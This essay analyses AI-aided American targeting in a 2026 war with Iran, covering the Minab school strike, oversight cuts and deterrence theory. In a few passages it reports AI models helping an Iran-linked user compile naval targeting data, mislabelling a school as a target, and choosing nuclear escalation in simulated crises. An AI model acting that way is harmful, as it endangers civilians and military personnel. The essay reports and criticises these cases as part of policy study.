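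The most persuasive part of the reply is that better information prevents mistakes. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, the central failures at Minab were a missed note and systems that did not share data. The military hopes AI will close such gaps. Software could compare each of 13,000 targets with recent satellite images, public maps and school websites faster than any human staff could, and flag every entry that nobody had checked for years. A military could use some of the time AI saves for such checks.

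That works only if the model is reliable and someone acts on its warnings. In November the AI testing company Vals reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 percent of simulated trials, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The result is a reason to doubt that newer models will catch such errors unless the military builds and tests them for that job. It doesn't concern Grok, and it can't explain the Minab strike, because Opus 5.5 is newer than any model the military had in February. If CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon already had software that issued the necessary warning.

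### The rules on human judgement

The Pentagon's main rule on the subject, Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in The Cipher Brief. It also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic operational tests. The January 2023 version doesn't define "appropriate" as a specific number of minutes or reviewers.

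The Minab strike could satisfy the directive's wording on human judgement. When an officer approves coordinates and a missile flies to them, a person has exercised judgement over the use of force, even if the information was bad. The rule is meant to guard against weapons selecting their own targets, and it offers much less protection when a person approves the wrong target.

The directive also fits Maven poorly, because it mostly covers weapons, which Georgia Tech classifies separately from decision-support systems. The targeting doctrine that Kane and Chaudhry cite is more relevant, because it covers the steps in which an analyst could have found the school. But it too depends on people having the time and data to carry out those steps properly.

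Policy in 2026 has pushed towards faster deployment. The January AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. It also told the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. The presidential memorandum of 5 June also called for deployment within a month. It said AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but according to Kane and Chaudhry it assigned no office or money to ensuring this.

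The defense secretary can rewrite a Pentagon directive without Congress's approval, so the promise that people will always decide could end with a change of policy. That is an argument for putting the promise into law.

### The offices that check for civilian harm

The Pentagon has cut about 90 percent from the teams that work to reduce civilian casualties, according to people familiar with the investigation in a Bloomberg report cited by Kalinin. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

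One person couldn't have kept up with about 340 targets a day. Working 12-hour shifts without a day off, they would have had roughly two minutes for each, and a team of ten would have had about 21 minutes. The team wouldn't have needed to examine the many targets far from civilians, but it would have had good reason to look at a building on the edge of a military base in a town. This is the clearest case of the Pentagon increasing the pace while removing people who might have caught a mistake.

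The offices that test software have shrunk too. Kane and Chaudhry report that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Responsible AI Office, in Stanley's organisation, began developing clearer tests in spring 2026 and then lost staff to a buyout programme and an order to return to in-person work. These cuts weaken the Pentagon's claim that its own safeguards are enough, whatever part AI played at Minab.

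### What Democrats in Congress have proposed

More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 12 March asking what role AI had played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal decisions in the war. They asked whether AI had identified the school as a target, according to Common Dreams.

International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* presents a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York alongside the news of Stanley's declaration, but the bill was not necessarily a response to Grok's use. Gillibrand made her statement about the bill earlier in June, probably before the government filed the declaration on June 15. She said that the most critical decisions must rest with "human beings, not unaccountable machines".

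Her bill would require people to keep ultimate authority over life-and-death decisions. It would also ban AI from nuclear arsenals, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapon systems. The bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons resemble the two limits that Anthropic tried to keep in its contract, but the bans would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model.

The bill would probably have changed little about the Iran campaign. The Pentagon already says people decide on every strike, and Maven isn't an autonomous weapon. A law addressing the problem at Minab would have to set standards for the review, such as a maximum age for the intelligence behind a target or minimum staffing for civilian-harm teams.

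In June the bill was still a proposal. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Gillibrand would have to introduce it again. The Republican defeats in November's midterm elections should improve its chances in the next Congress, although Trump could veto it.

Passing a law may not be enough either. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 set deadlines for the Pentagon to create a place to test AI safely, a team to evaluate it and a committee to assign responsibility for overseeing it. In August, Kane and Chaudhry reported that the deadlines had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of the three.

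## Whether faster strikes win wars or deter them

Even if the Pentagon repaired its checks and AI let American forces hit more targets without making more mistakes, Michael would still need to show that this deters war. A military can become much better at destroying things without discouraging anyone from starting a war.

The outbreak of the Iran war doesn't count against Michael's argument about deterrence, because the United States and Israel attacked first. But the campaign let foreign governments see AI-aided bombing, and Iran's behaviour since April shows how one of them reacted.

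### What an adversary weighs

The standard theory of deterrence comes largely from two Cold War-era Americans, the political scientist Glenn Snyder and the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Snyder wrote that a government considering an attack makes four estimates: how much it values its objective, how likely it is to achieve it, how the defender might respond, and how much it would lose from each response. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) adds that the threat "one more step and I shoot" stops people only if they believe they will be safe if they stand still.

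A rough calculation multiplies the value of the prize by the chance of winning it, subtracts the expected harm from retaliation, and compares the result with what the government expects if it holds back. In the table, the prize is worth 100 and the harm from retaliation is 40. The percentages are the adversary's beliefs, and all the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Chance of winning | Chance of retaliation | Value of attacking | Value of holding back | Choice |
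|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 80% | 60 − 32 = 28 | 20 | Attack |
| AI works and the adversary believes it | 40% | 80% | 40 − 32 = 8 | 20 | Hold back |
| AI works but the adversary doesn't know | 60% | 80% | 60 − 32 = 28 | 20 | Attack |
| Adversary doubts that Washington would retaliate | 40% | 20% | 40 − 8 = 32 | 20 | Attack |
| Adversary expects an American attack anyway | 40% | 80% | 40 − 32 = 8 | −10 | Attack |

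Better targeting deters an attack only if the adversary knows about it, expects Washington to use it, and believes that holding back will keep the adversary safe. Michael's argument that a battle can be won before it begins is almost entirely about the chance of winning. Real leaders don't calculate this neatly, and some go to war because they fear losing power at home, but even this simplified account shows that deterrence depends on much more than good software.

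### Showing software without giving it away

China's planners can count American ships and missile launchers by satellite, but they can't see how quickly an American staff turns a radar signal into an approved target. They have to infer that speed from official claims, exercises and wars.

Claims are easy to make. Stanley made his to help keep a supplier's power on, and any Chinese analyst who reads the court file will know that. The Army's exercises with a much smaller targeting staff are more convincing, but the Army designed them and chose what to publish.

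The Pentagon could prove more by explaining how its software finds a hidden launcher, but that would also teach an enemy how to hide one. *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article by Brendan Green and Austin Long on secret military capabilities in the Cold War, studies this dilemma. A state risks less by revealing a capability if the enemy can't do much to counter it. Targeting software is riskier to reveal if it relies on one clue, such as a vehicle's shape or a unit's radio habits, because the enemy can change the clue. Speed is safer to advertise, since a slow staff can't become fast just by learning that its opponent is.

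Use in war is the most persuasive demonstration of military AI, and foreign militaries noticed its use against Iran. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, described AI in Epic Fury as working "at theatre scale" to combine intelligence and identify targets. It treated the campaign and the January raid on Venezuela as a turning point for Australia's own forces.

An adversary would probably read the campaign more sceptically than Australia, which is an ally. It could count the strikes but not tell how many the Americans would have managed without language models. It would also notice that conditions were favourable. Hegseth said of Iran on 8 April, "We own their skies," according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). Katrina Manson told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that the Pentagon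 began Project Maven because it worried about a war with China, which could involve satellites and be fought without control of the air. The Americans used the software in much easier conditions in Iran.

After Minab, every foreign military also knows that American planners may rely on outdated intelligence. A sensible opponent will exploit this weakness by using decoys and moving its equipment often.

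### Will and restraint

AI may make an American threat more believable by reducing the losses that Paparo worried about. The Iran campaign also left little doubt that Trump was willing to bomb a country that couldn't do the same to the United States.

China could hit back far harder than Iran and has nuclear weapons. If leaders in Beijing doubt that an American president would risk that retaliation over Taiwan, software that finds targets faster doesn't remove their doubt. Low-risk strikes also reveal less about a president's resolve than sending troops does, because they don't show how much he would endure for the same cause.

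The politics of the war probably added to any such doubt. The Pentagon put the war's military cost at $48.3 billion by November. That month, Trump's party lost both houses of Congress, partly because of the war's effect on prices.

Above all, the campaign damaged the belief that restraint brings safety. Washington was negotiating with Iran when the bombing began. On 6 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the Americans had "bombed the negotiating table" and betrayed every round of talks (ABC News, *Ball in America's court, Araghchi says amid stalled peace talks*, 2026). Araghchi has reason to blame Washington, which accuses Iran of breaking its own promises, but even an unfair belief affects behaviour. A government that expects an attack however it behaves has less to lose by striking first or building a nuclear weapon, and none of Michael's four premises addresses this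 problem.

### What the United States wanted, and what it got

On 2 March Trump named four objectives: destroying Iran's missiles and the means to make them, annihilating its navy, keeping it from ever getting a nuclear weapon, and stopping it from arming and directing allied groups abroad. The White House's *President Trump’s Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) collects dozens of statements by officials to show that these aims never changed, but the statements differ somewhat. By 30 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio's four objectives were the air force, the navy, missile launchers and arms factories. His list left out the allied groups, and he now wanted a "severe diminishing" of Iran's ability to launch missiles.

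Officials also disagreed about Iran's government. Grieco writes in *The Limits of Airpower Against Iran* that Trump opened the war by demanding that Iran's security forces lay down their arms. Two days later, Vice President JD Vance called the fate of the regime "incidental" to stopping Iran from getting a nuclear bomb.

| Aim on 2 March | Pentagon's account on 8 April | Later events |
|---|---|---|
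| Destroy missiles and their production | More than 80 percent of missile facilities gone, about 90 percent of weapons factories attacked | Iran was rebuilding its stocks by October |
| Annihilate the navy | 150 ships and half of the Revolutionary Guard's small attack boats sunk | Iran was still sending out mine-laying drones in December |
| Stop support for allied groups | No figure | Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen launched an offensive in September |
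| Prevent a nuclear weapon | About 80 percent of the nuclear industrial base hit | Left to talks that have stalled |

Hegseth said on 8 April that Iran could no longer build missiles, rockets, launchers or drones. By 21 October Iran was working to repair its military plants and replace lost weapons, according to CBS News' *Iran says indirect talks with U.S. on ceasefire proposal continue*. Iran's parliament had just approved a veteran of the missile industry as defence minister, replacing the one who died on the first day of the war. The rebuilding shows that Hegseth overstated how long the damage would last, but not that the strikes failed, since they clearly destroyed a great deal.

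The political result is worse for Washington. On 7 April Iran agreed to a ceasefire and two weeks of safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil leaves the Persian Gulf. The arrangement soon broke down, and the United States began a naval blockade. On 17 June, two days after the government filed Stanley's declaration, Trump signed an interim agreement. According to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), the agreement called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and let it sell oil freely again, which the Associated Press described as a major American concession. The uranium clause also shows that Iran still had the material after 38 days of bombing.

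The agreement began to break down almost immediately. NPR's *What you need to know about the preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* explains that Vance put off his trip to the first talks while Israel was still bombing Lebanon, although the agreement promised an end to military operations there. By 27 June Iran was attacking American sites in the Gulf in response to new American strikes, according to Iranian state media cited in Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). RFE/RL's *Trump Says US Agrees To Further Talks With Iran* reported that Trump declared the ceasefire over in July.

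*Stalemate on the strait as deadline for US-Iran agreement expires* (Abdalla, 2026) reports that the deadline for turning the interim deal into a lasting one then passed in mid-August with the two governments at an impasse. Nine days after that report, Michael told his Washington audience that he hoped AI could win battles before they began.

On 4 December Iran's top security official said that Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable. Commercial tankers were still being attacked, and the American blockade had redirected at least 163 vessels, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Trump argued that the blockade was hurting Iran's economy so much that he needed neither new strikes nor a deal. By his account, the pressure now comes from a blockade, a slow method that depends little on how fast anyone can pick targets.

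Iran's conduct since April is the most direct evidence of how AI-aided bombing affects an adversary, and it is mixed. The campaign didn't deter Iran from attacking ships and American bases, and in late November other governments accused it of a deadly drone attack in Kuwait (CBS News, *Iran accused of deadly drone attack in Kuwait*). But ABC News noted that the two sides haven't returned to the intense fighting of the early weeks. Fear of another 38 days of bombing may be one reason. Iran may also have too few missiles left for a bigger fight, or may think that harassing tankers already gives it enough leverage.

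### Arquilla's objection

John Arquilla, a longtime American defence analyst, makes the sceptics' best case in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an August 2026 essay for the magazine Noema. He says people in the Pentagon have told him they hope AI will make strategic bombing, meaning attacks on an enemy's homeland, succeed where it used to fail. He thinks the bombing of Iran has already proved that hope wrong, because it "clearly failed to cow Tehran into submission".

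His evidence is mostly historical. American bombers flattened North Korea's cities, and the war ended in a draw. They dropped more tonnage on North Vietnam than on Nazi Germany, and the United States lost. In 1999, 78 days of bombing helped persuade Serbia to leave Kosovo but did negligible damage to its concealed ground forces. In 2001 the Taliban held out for weeks, until American aircraft switched to supporting local fighters working with US special forces.

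*In Iran, air power fails America once again* (Arquilla, 2026) made a version of this argument in April. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote as the war began that bombing was unlikely to produce the result Trump promised. Both pieces appeared before the summer's diplomacy failed.

The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on the AI working badly. If Maven had chosen every target perfectly, Iran's leaders would still have had to decide whether to give in. The first strikes had killed the Supreme Leader, and his successors could reasonably fear losing power or their lives if they surrendered. Hitting the next thousand targets faster doesn't reduce that fear and may increase it.

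Iran doesn't need a fleet to frighten tanker owners and insurers in the strait, because they respond to the risk of a single mine or drone. The Pentagon said it had sunk more than 90 percent of the regular navy but only half of the Guard's small attack boats. A country can hide and replace small, cheap weapons while its enemy is destroying its warships.

The history is weaker evidence than Arquilla suggests, though. He writes that bombing Iraq's cities and infrastructure did little for the ground forces in 1991, but coalition aircraft also spent weeks attacking the Iraqi army, which then collapsed in about 100 hours. His older cases also can't show what AI adds, because none involved it. Small Wars Journal's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026) summarises a milder view from the law professor Michael Schmitt, who thinks air power alone is unlikely to bring victory but can have strategic effects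 as part of a wider approach.

Arquilla also favours using AI for maintenance, supply and cyber defence, and above all for drones that support troops. Some Ukrainian operators guide several drones towards a battle and pick targets, then let software carry out the final attack, which it can do even when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. He cites a 2019 war game at Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, in which a small defending force with AI-run reconnaissance beat a much larger attacker.

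These examples support Michael's argument more than the bombing of Iran does, because they show AI helping a defender stop an attack, which deterrence by denial requires. A general planning to invade Taiwan should worry more about swarms of cheap drones than about how many buildings American aircraft can hit in a day. Even so, Russia has kept attacking despite Ukraine's drones, so being able to stop attacks doesn't guarantee deterrence.

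### Compelling Iran and deterring China

Michael's defenders can reply that Arquilla judges the campaign by the wrong standard. Officers receive a list of things to destroy, and politicians decide what destroying them should achieve. If software helped the officers work through the list, it worked as intended, and the stalemate over the strait is a failure of policy. The White House strengthened this defence by describing most of its aims as things to destroy.

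Schelling's distinction between deterrence and what he called compellence gives them a better argument. A government can give in to deterrence quietly by carrying on as before, but giving in to compellence means visibly changing course. Opening a strait and giving up uranium are both public acts of submission, which is why governments resist them. The failure to compel Iran is therefore only weak evidence that the same weapons couldn't deter China. Michael was also talking about future wars, not this one.

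If the Iran campaign is a poor test of deterrence, the 2,000 targets in Stanley's declaration are also poor evidence for it.

Chinese leaders may not care about the distinction either. They would want to know whether a government can withstand the heaviest American air attacks and still get what it wants. Iran is an encouraging example for anyone thinking of defying Washington, because it lost its leader and most of its navy yet was still setting conditions for the strait nine months later.

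But fast targeting could do far more against an invasion of Taiwan than it did in the Gulf, if the American satellites, networks and missiles survived the opening attack. An invasion force would have to cross about 100 miles of open water in large ships, which are much easier to find than mines or small boats and much harder to replace.

### What China and Iran did with AI

Censors screen the Chinese military writing that outsiders see, and the writers often use foreign wars to argue for changes at home. An article praising or mocking the American performance in Iran therefore doesn't reveal whether Beijing has become more cautious. China's response to the American victory over Iraq in 1991 is more informative. Chinese officers studied that war closely, and in 1993 the leadership told the armed forces to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions. Taylor Fravel describes the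 change in *Active Defense* (2019), a history of Chinese military strategy. China was impressed, and it responded with decades of investment in missiles, satellites and networks.

AI is already part of that effort. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Iran campaign will probably make Chinese planners want more of the same technology. The campaign could still deter China while it catches up, but that caution might last only until the gap closes.

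A Chinese company also appears to have helped Iran in the war. MizarVision, a Shanghai satellite firm, published free images of American forces in the region, with AI-generated labels on F-22 fighters in Israel, radar aircraft in Saudi Arabia and air-defence batteries in Jordan. Iran later attacked some of the sites, according to a Flight Global report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Iran might have attacked them anyway, since the locations of large air bases are well known. But the images would have given it something close to Maven's first steps without the need to build the software.

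Iran-linked users also tried American AI. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted an account that used Claude to collect public information on US naval forces and turn it into targeting recommendations (Schuler, *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, 2026; CBS News, *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, 2026). The disclosure was part of a 154-page report on how hostile users exploit the company's models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran used Claude to target US Navy, Israeli individuals*.

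IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026) gives the most detail. The user compiled "targeting handbooks" and, with Claude's help, wrote a program to track ships using open sources. The material included transponder codes for ships and aircraft, scripts for ordering commercial satellite images, and names of American personnel taken from the captions of public military photographs. The user also had Claude catalogue known flaws in satellite terminals of the kind ships carry.

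Anthropic didn't know whether any of this had served an Iranian operation. Hitting a ship is also much harder than tracking one, because the attacker needs the ship's current position when the missile arrives and a missile that can get past its defenses. The episode matters more for how little the user needed. The United States relied on Claude in the opening days of the war through a secret network and years of integration work, while an Iran-linked user got help from the same family of models with an ordinary account.

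Anthropic could at least find and block that account. Nobody can do the same to a model running on Iran's own computers.

### Models that others can copy

Copying makes the problem harder. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) explains distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student on the answers. This works even when the teacher's inner workings are secret, because the developer needs only the answers. American limits on chip exports therefore do less to keep rivals behind, since training a student takes much less computing power than training a model from raw data alone.

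Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable student model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the Stanford team started from Llama and trained it on answers from an OpenAI model. The $600 covered only that last stage. Someone has to build a good base model first, and the student usually remains weaker than its teacher.

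Still, the gap has shrunk. Elbaum cites Stanford's *AI Index*, which puts the leading American model 2.7 percent ahead of the leading Chinese one on a public ranking called Arena, down from 17 percent in 2023. Arena scores are based on which of two answers people prefer. They don't measure how well a model reads radar reports, so the military gap could be larger or smaller.

Deployment speed also matters, because the lead that counts in a war is the gap between models plus any difference in how long each military takes to put one to use. Suppose Chinese models trail by six months and both militaries need a year to field a new one. American forces then have a six-month lead. If the Pentagon meets its own target of 30 days while China still takes a year, the lead grows to about 17 months. If China takes a month and the Pentagon takes a year, China is five months ahead. All the delays in this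 example are invented except the 30-day target. This is the best argument for Michael's impatience about adoption, because it doesn't depend on American laboratories staying far ahead.

Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place staff inside AI companies and get exclusive use of breakthrough models before their public release. That would help American forces fight, but it would do little to deter adversaries as long as the head start stayed secret. If the Pentagon announced it, it would again face the problem of showing what its software can do without giving the software away.

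Even an excellent copied model also would not give Iran the things Maven connects, such as stealth bombers, a worldwide satellite network and crews who have practised together for years. The advantage most at risk is the one that comes from the model alone, which is the part of the Iran campaign that Stanley credited to Grok.

### Who gains by striking first

Faster targeting might make a war more likely. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described two sides that would both prefer peace but attack because each fears the other is about to. The danger grows with the advantage of attacking first.

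Suppose a country expects to lose 100 if the enemy strikes first and 80 if it strikes first itself. It should attack only if it thinks the enemy is at least 80 percent likely to do so, because below that level waiting costs less on average. Now suppose faster targeting lets the first striker destroy so much that going first costs only 40. The threshold falls to 40 percent. A crisis that both sides would once have sat out becomes one in which a moderately worried leader attacks. (These numbers are invented too.)

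The opening of the Iran war shows how much a first strike can achieve. Within a day, American and Israeli forces had killed the Supreme Leader and the defence minister. Other governments will want forces that can survive such an attack. They can hide and scatter their missiles, which is fairly safe. They can also let local commanders fire without orders, or plan to shoot first, both of which make accidental war more likely.

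The question is hardest for missile launchers on trucks, because several nuclear powers depend on them to survive a surprise attack. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said 4,000 of the targets in Iran were "dynamic", meaning they turned up during the fighting. If Chinese planners concluded that American software could find moving launchers in minutes, they might fear losing their nuclear deterrent in a crisis and feel pressure to use it early.

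The same campaign also provides some evidence against this view. Three weeks in, Admiral Cooper said Iran could no longer launch missiles and drones "at the high rates seen at the beginning". That was a success, but Iran was still launching them even though the opposing air force could fly over the country almost at will. China is much larger and better defended, so it would be very reckless for a planner to promise to destroy all its launchers at once.

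Speed can also help the side that waits. If a defender can find and hit an invasion fleet within hours of its sailing, it has no need to attack the ports first. Staff who prepare options in one hour instead of ten could give a president nine more hours to think. But while software that is good at spotting ships moving towards Taiwan makes waiting safer, software that is good at finding hidden nuclear launchers makes it more dangerous. The Pentagon can decide which of these it develops and advertises. Michael's phrase about winning a battle before it begins could easily sound to Beijing like a plan to strike first.

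A separate worry is that AI may escalate a crisis to nuclear use. Arquilla reports that Kenneth Payne of King's College London recently ran 21 simulated crises using Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent) and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. Arquilla attributes this to AI's lack of moral horror at nuclear war. The models may also have treated the exercise as a game in which escalation had no real consequences.

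Either way, the result is about models that make decisions for a country, while the language models in Maven summarise and draft for people who choose conventional targets. The result would bear more directly on deterrence if leaders began asking such models for advice in a crisis. Arquilla says that senior American officials have used AI on national strategy and crisis decisions for years and that this work has sped up in 2026.

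### Evidence of an attack that never came

Successful deterrence leaves nothing to photograph. If China doesn't attack Taiwan in 2027, Michael could credit AI, an admiral could credit submarines, and a Chinese economist could point to trade. To show that AI had deterred an attack, someone would need to establish several facts:

- The adversary's leaders had a plan to attack and were seriously considering it.
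- They knew about American AI-aided targeting and believed it would work against them.
- That belief lowered their estimate of success or raised their estimate of the cost.
- They cancelled or postponed the attack for that reason, when nothing else had changed enough to explain it.

Evidence of this kind usually comes from captured archives or defectors. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American researchers used recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings to study what had and hadn't worried him. Even with those records, historians argue about why he didn't use chemical weapons in 1991. Comparable Chinese records may stay closed for decades.

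Weaker evidence of deterrence could come sooner. If China spent heavily on decoys, jamming and spare command posts, that would show it took American targeting seriously, though it might still be preparing to fight. If it delayed a major exercise near Taiwan just after an American demonstration, that would be stronger evidence, especially if it happened more than once.

Researchers could also run war games in which specialists on Chinese strategy play Beijing. Some teams would face an American force with AI-aided targeting and others the same force without it, and the organisers would compare how often each group chose to attack. A third group could face the AI-aided force without being told about the AI, to test whether knowing about it made the difference.
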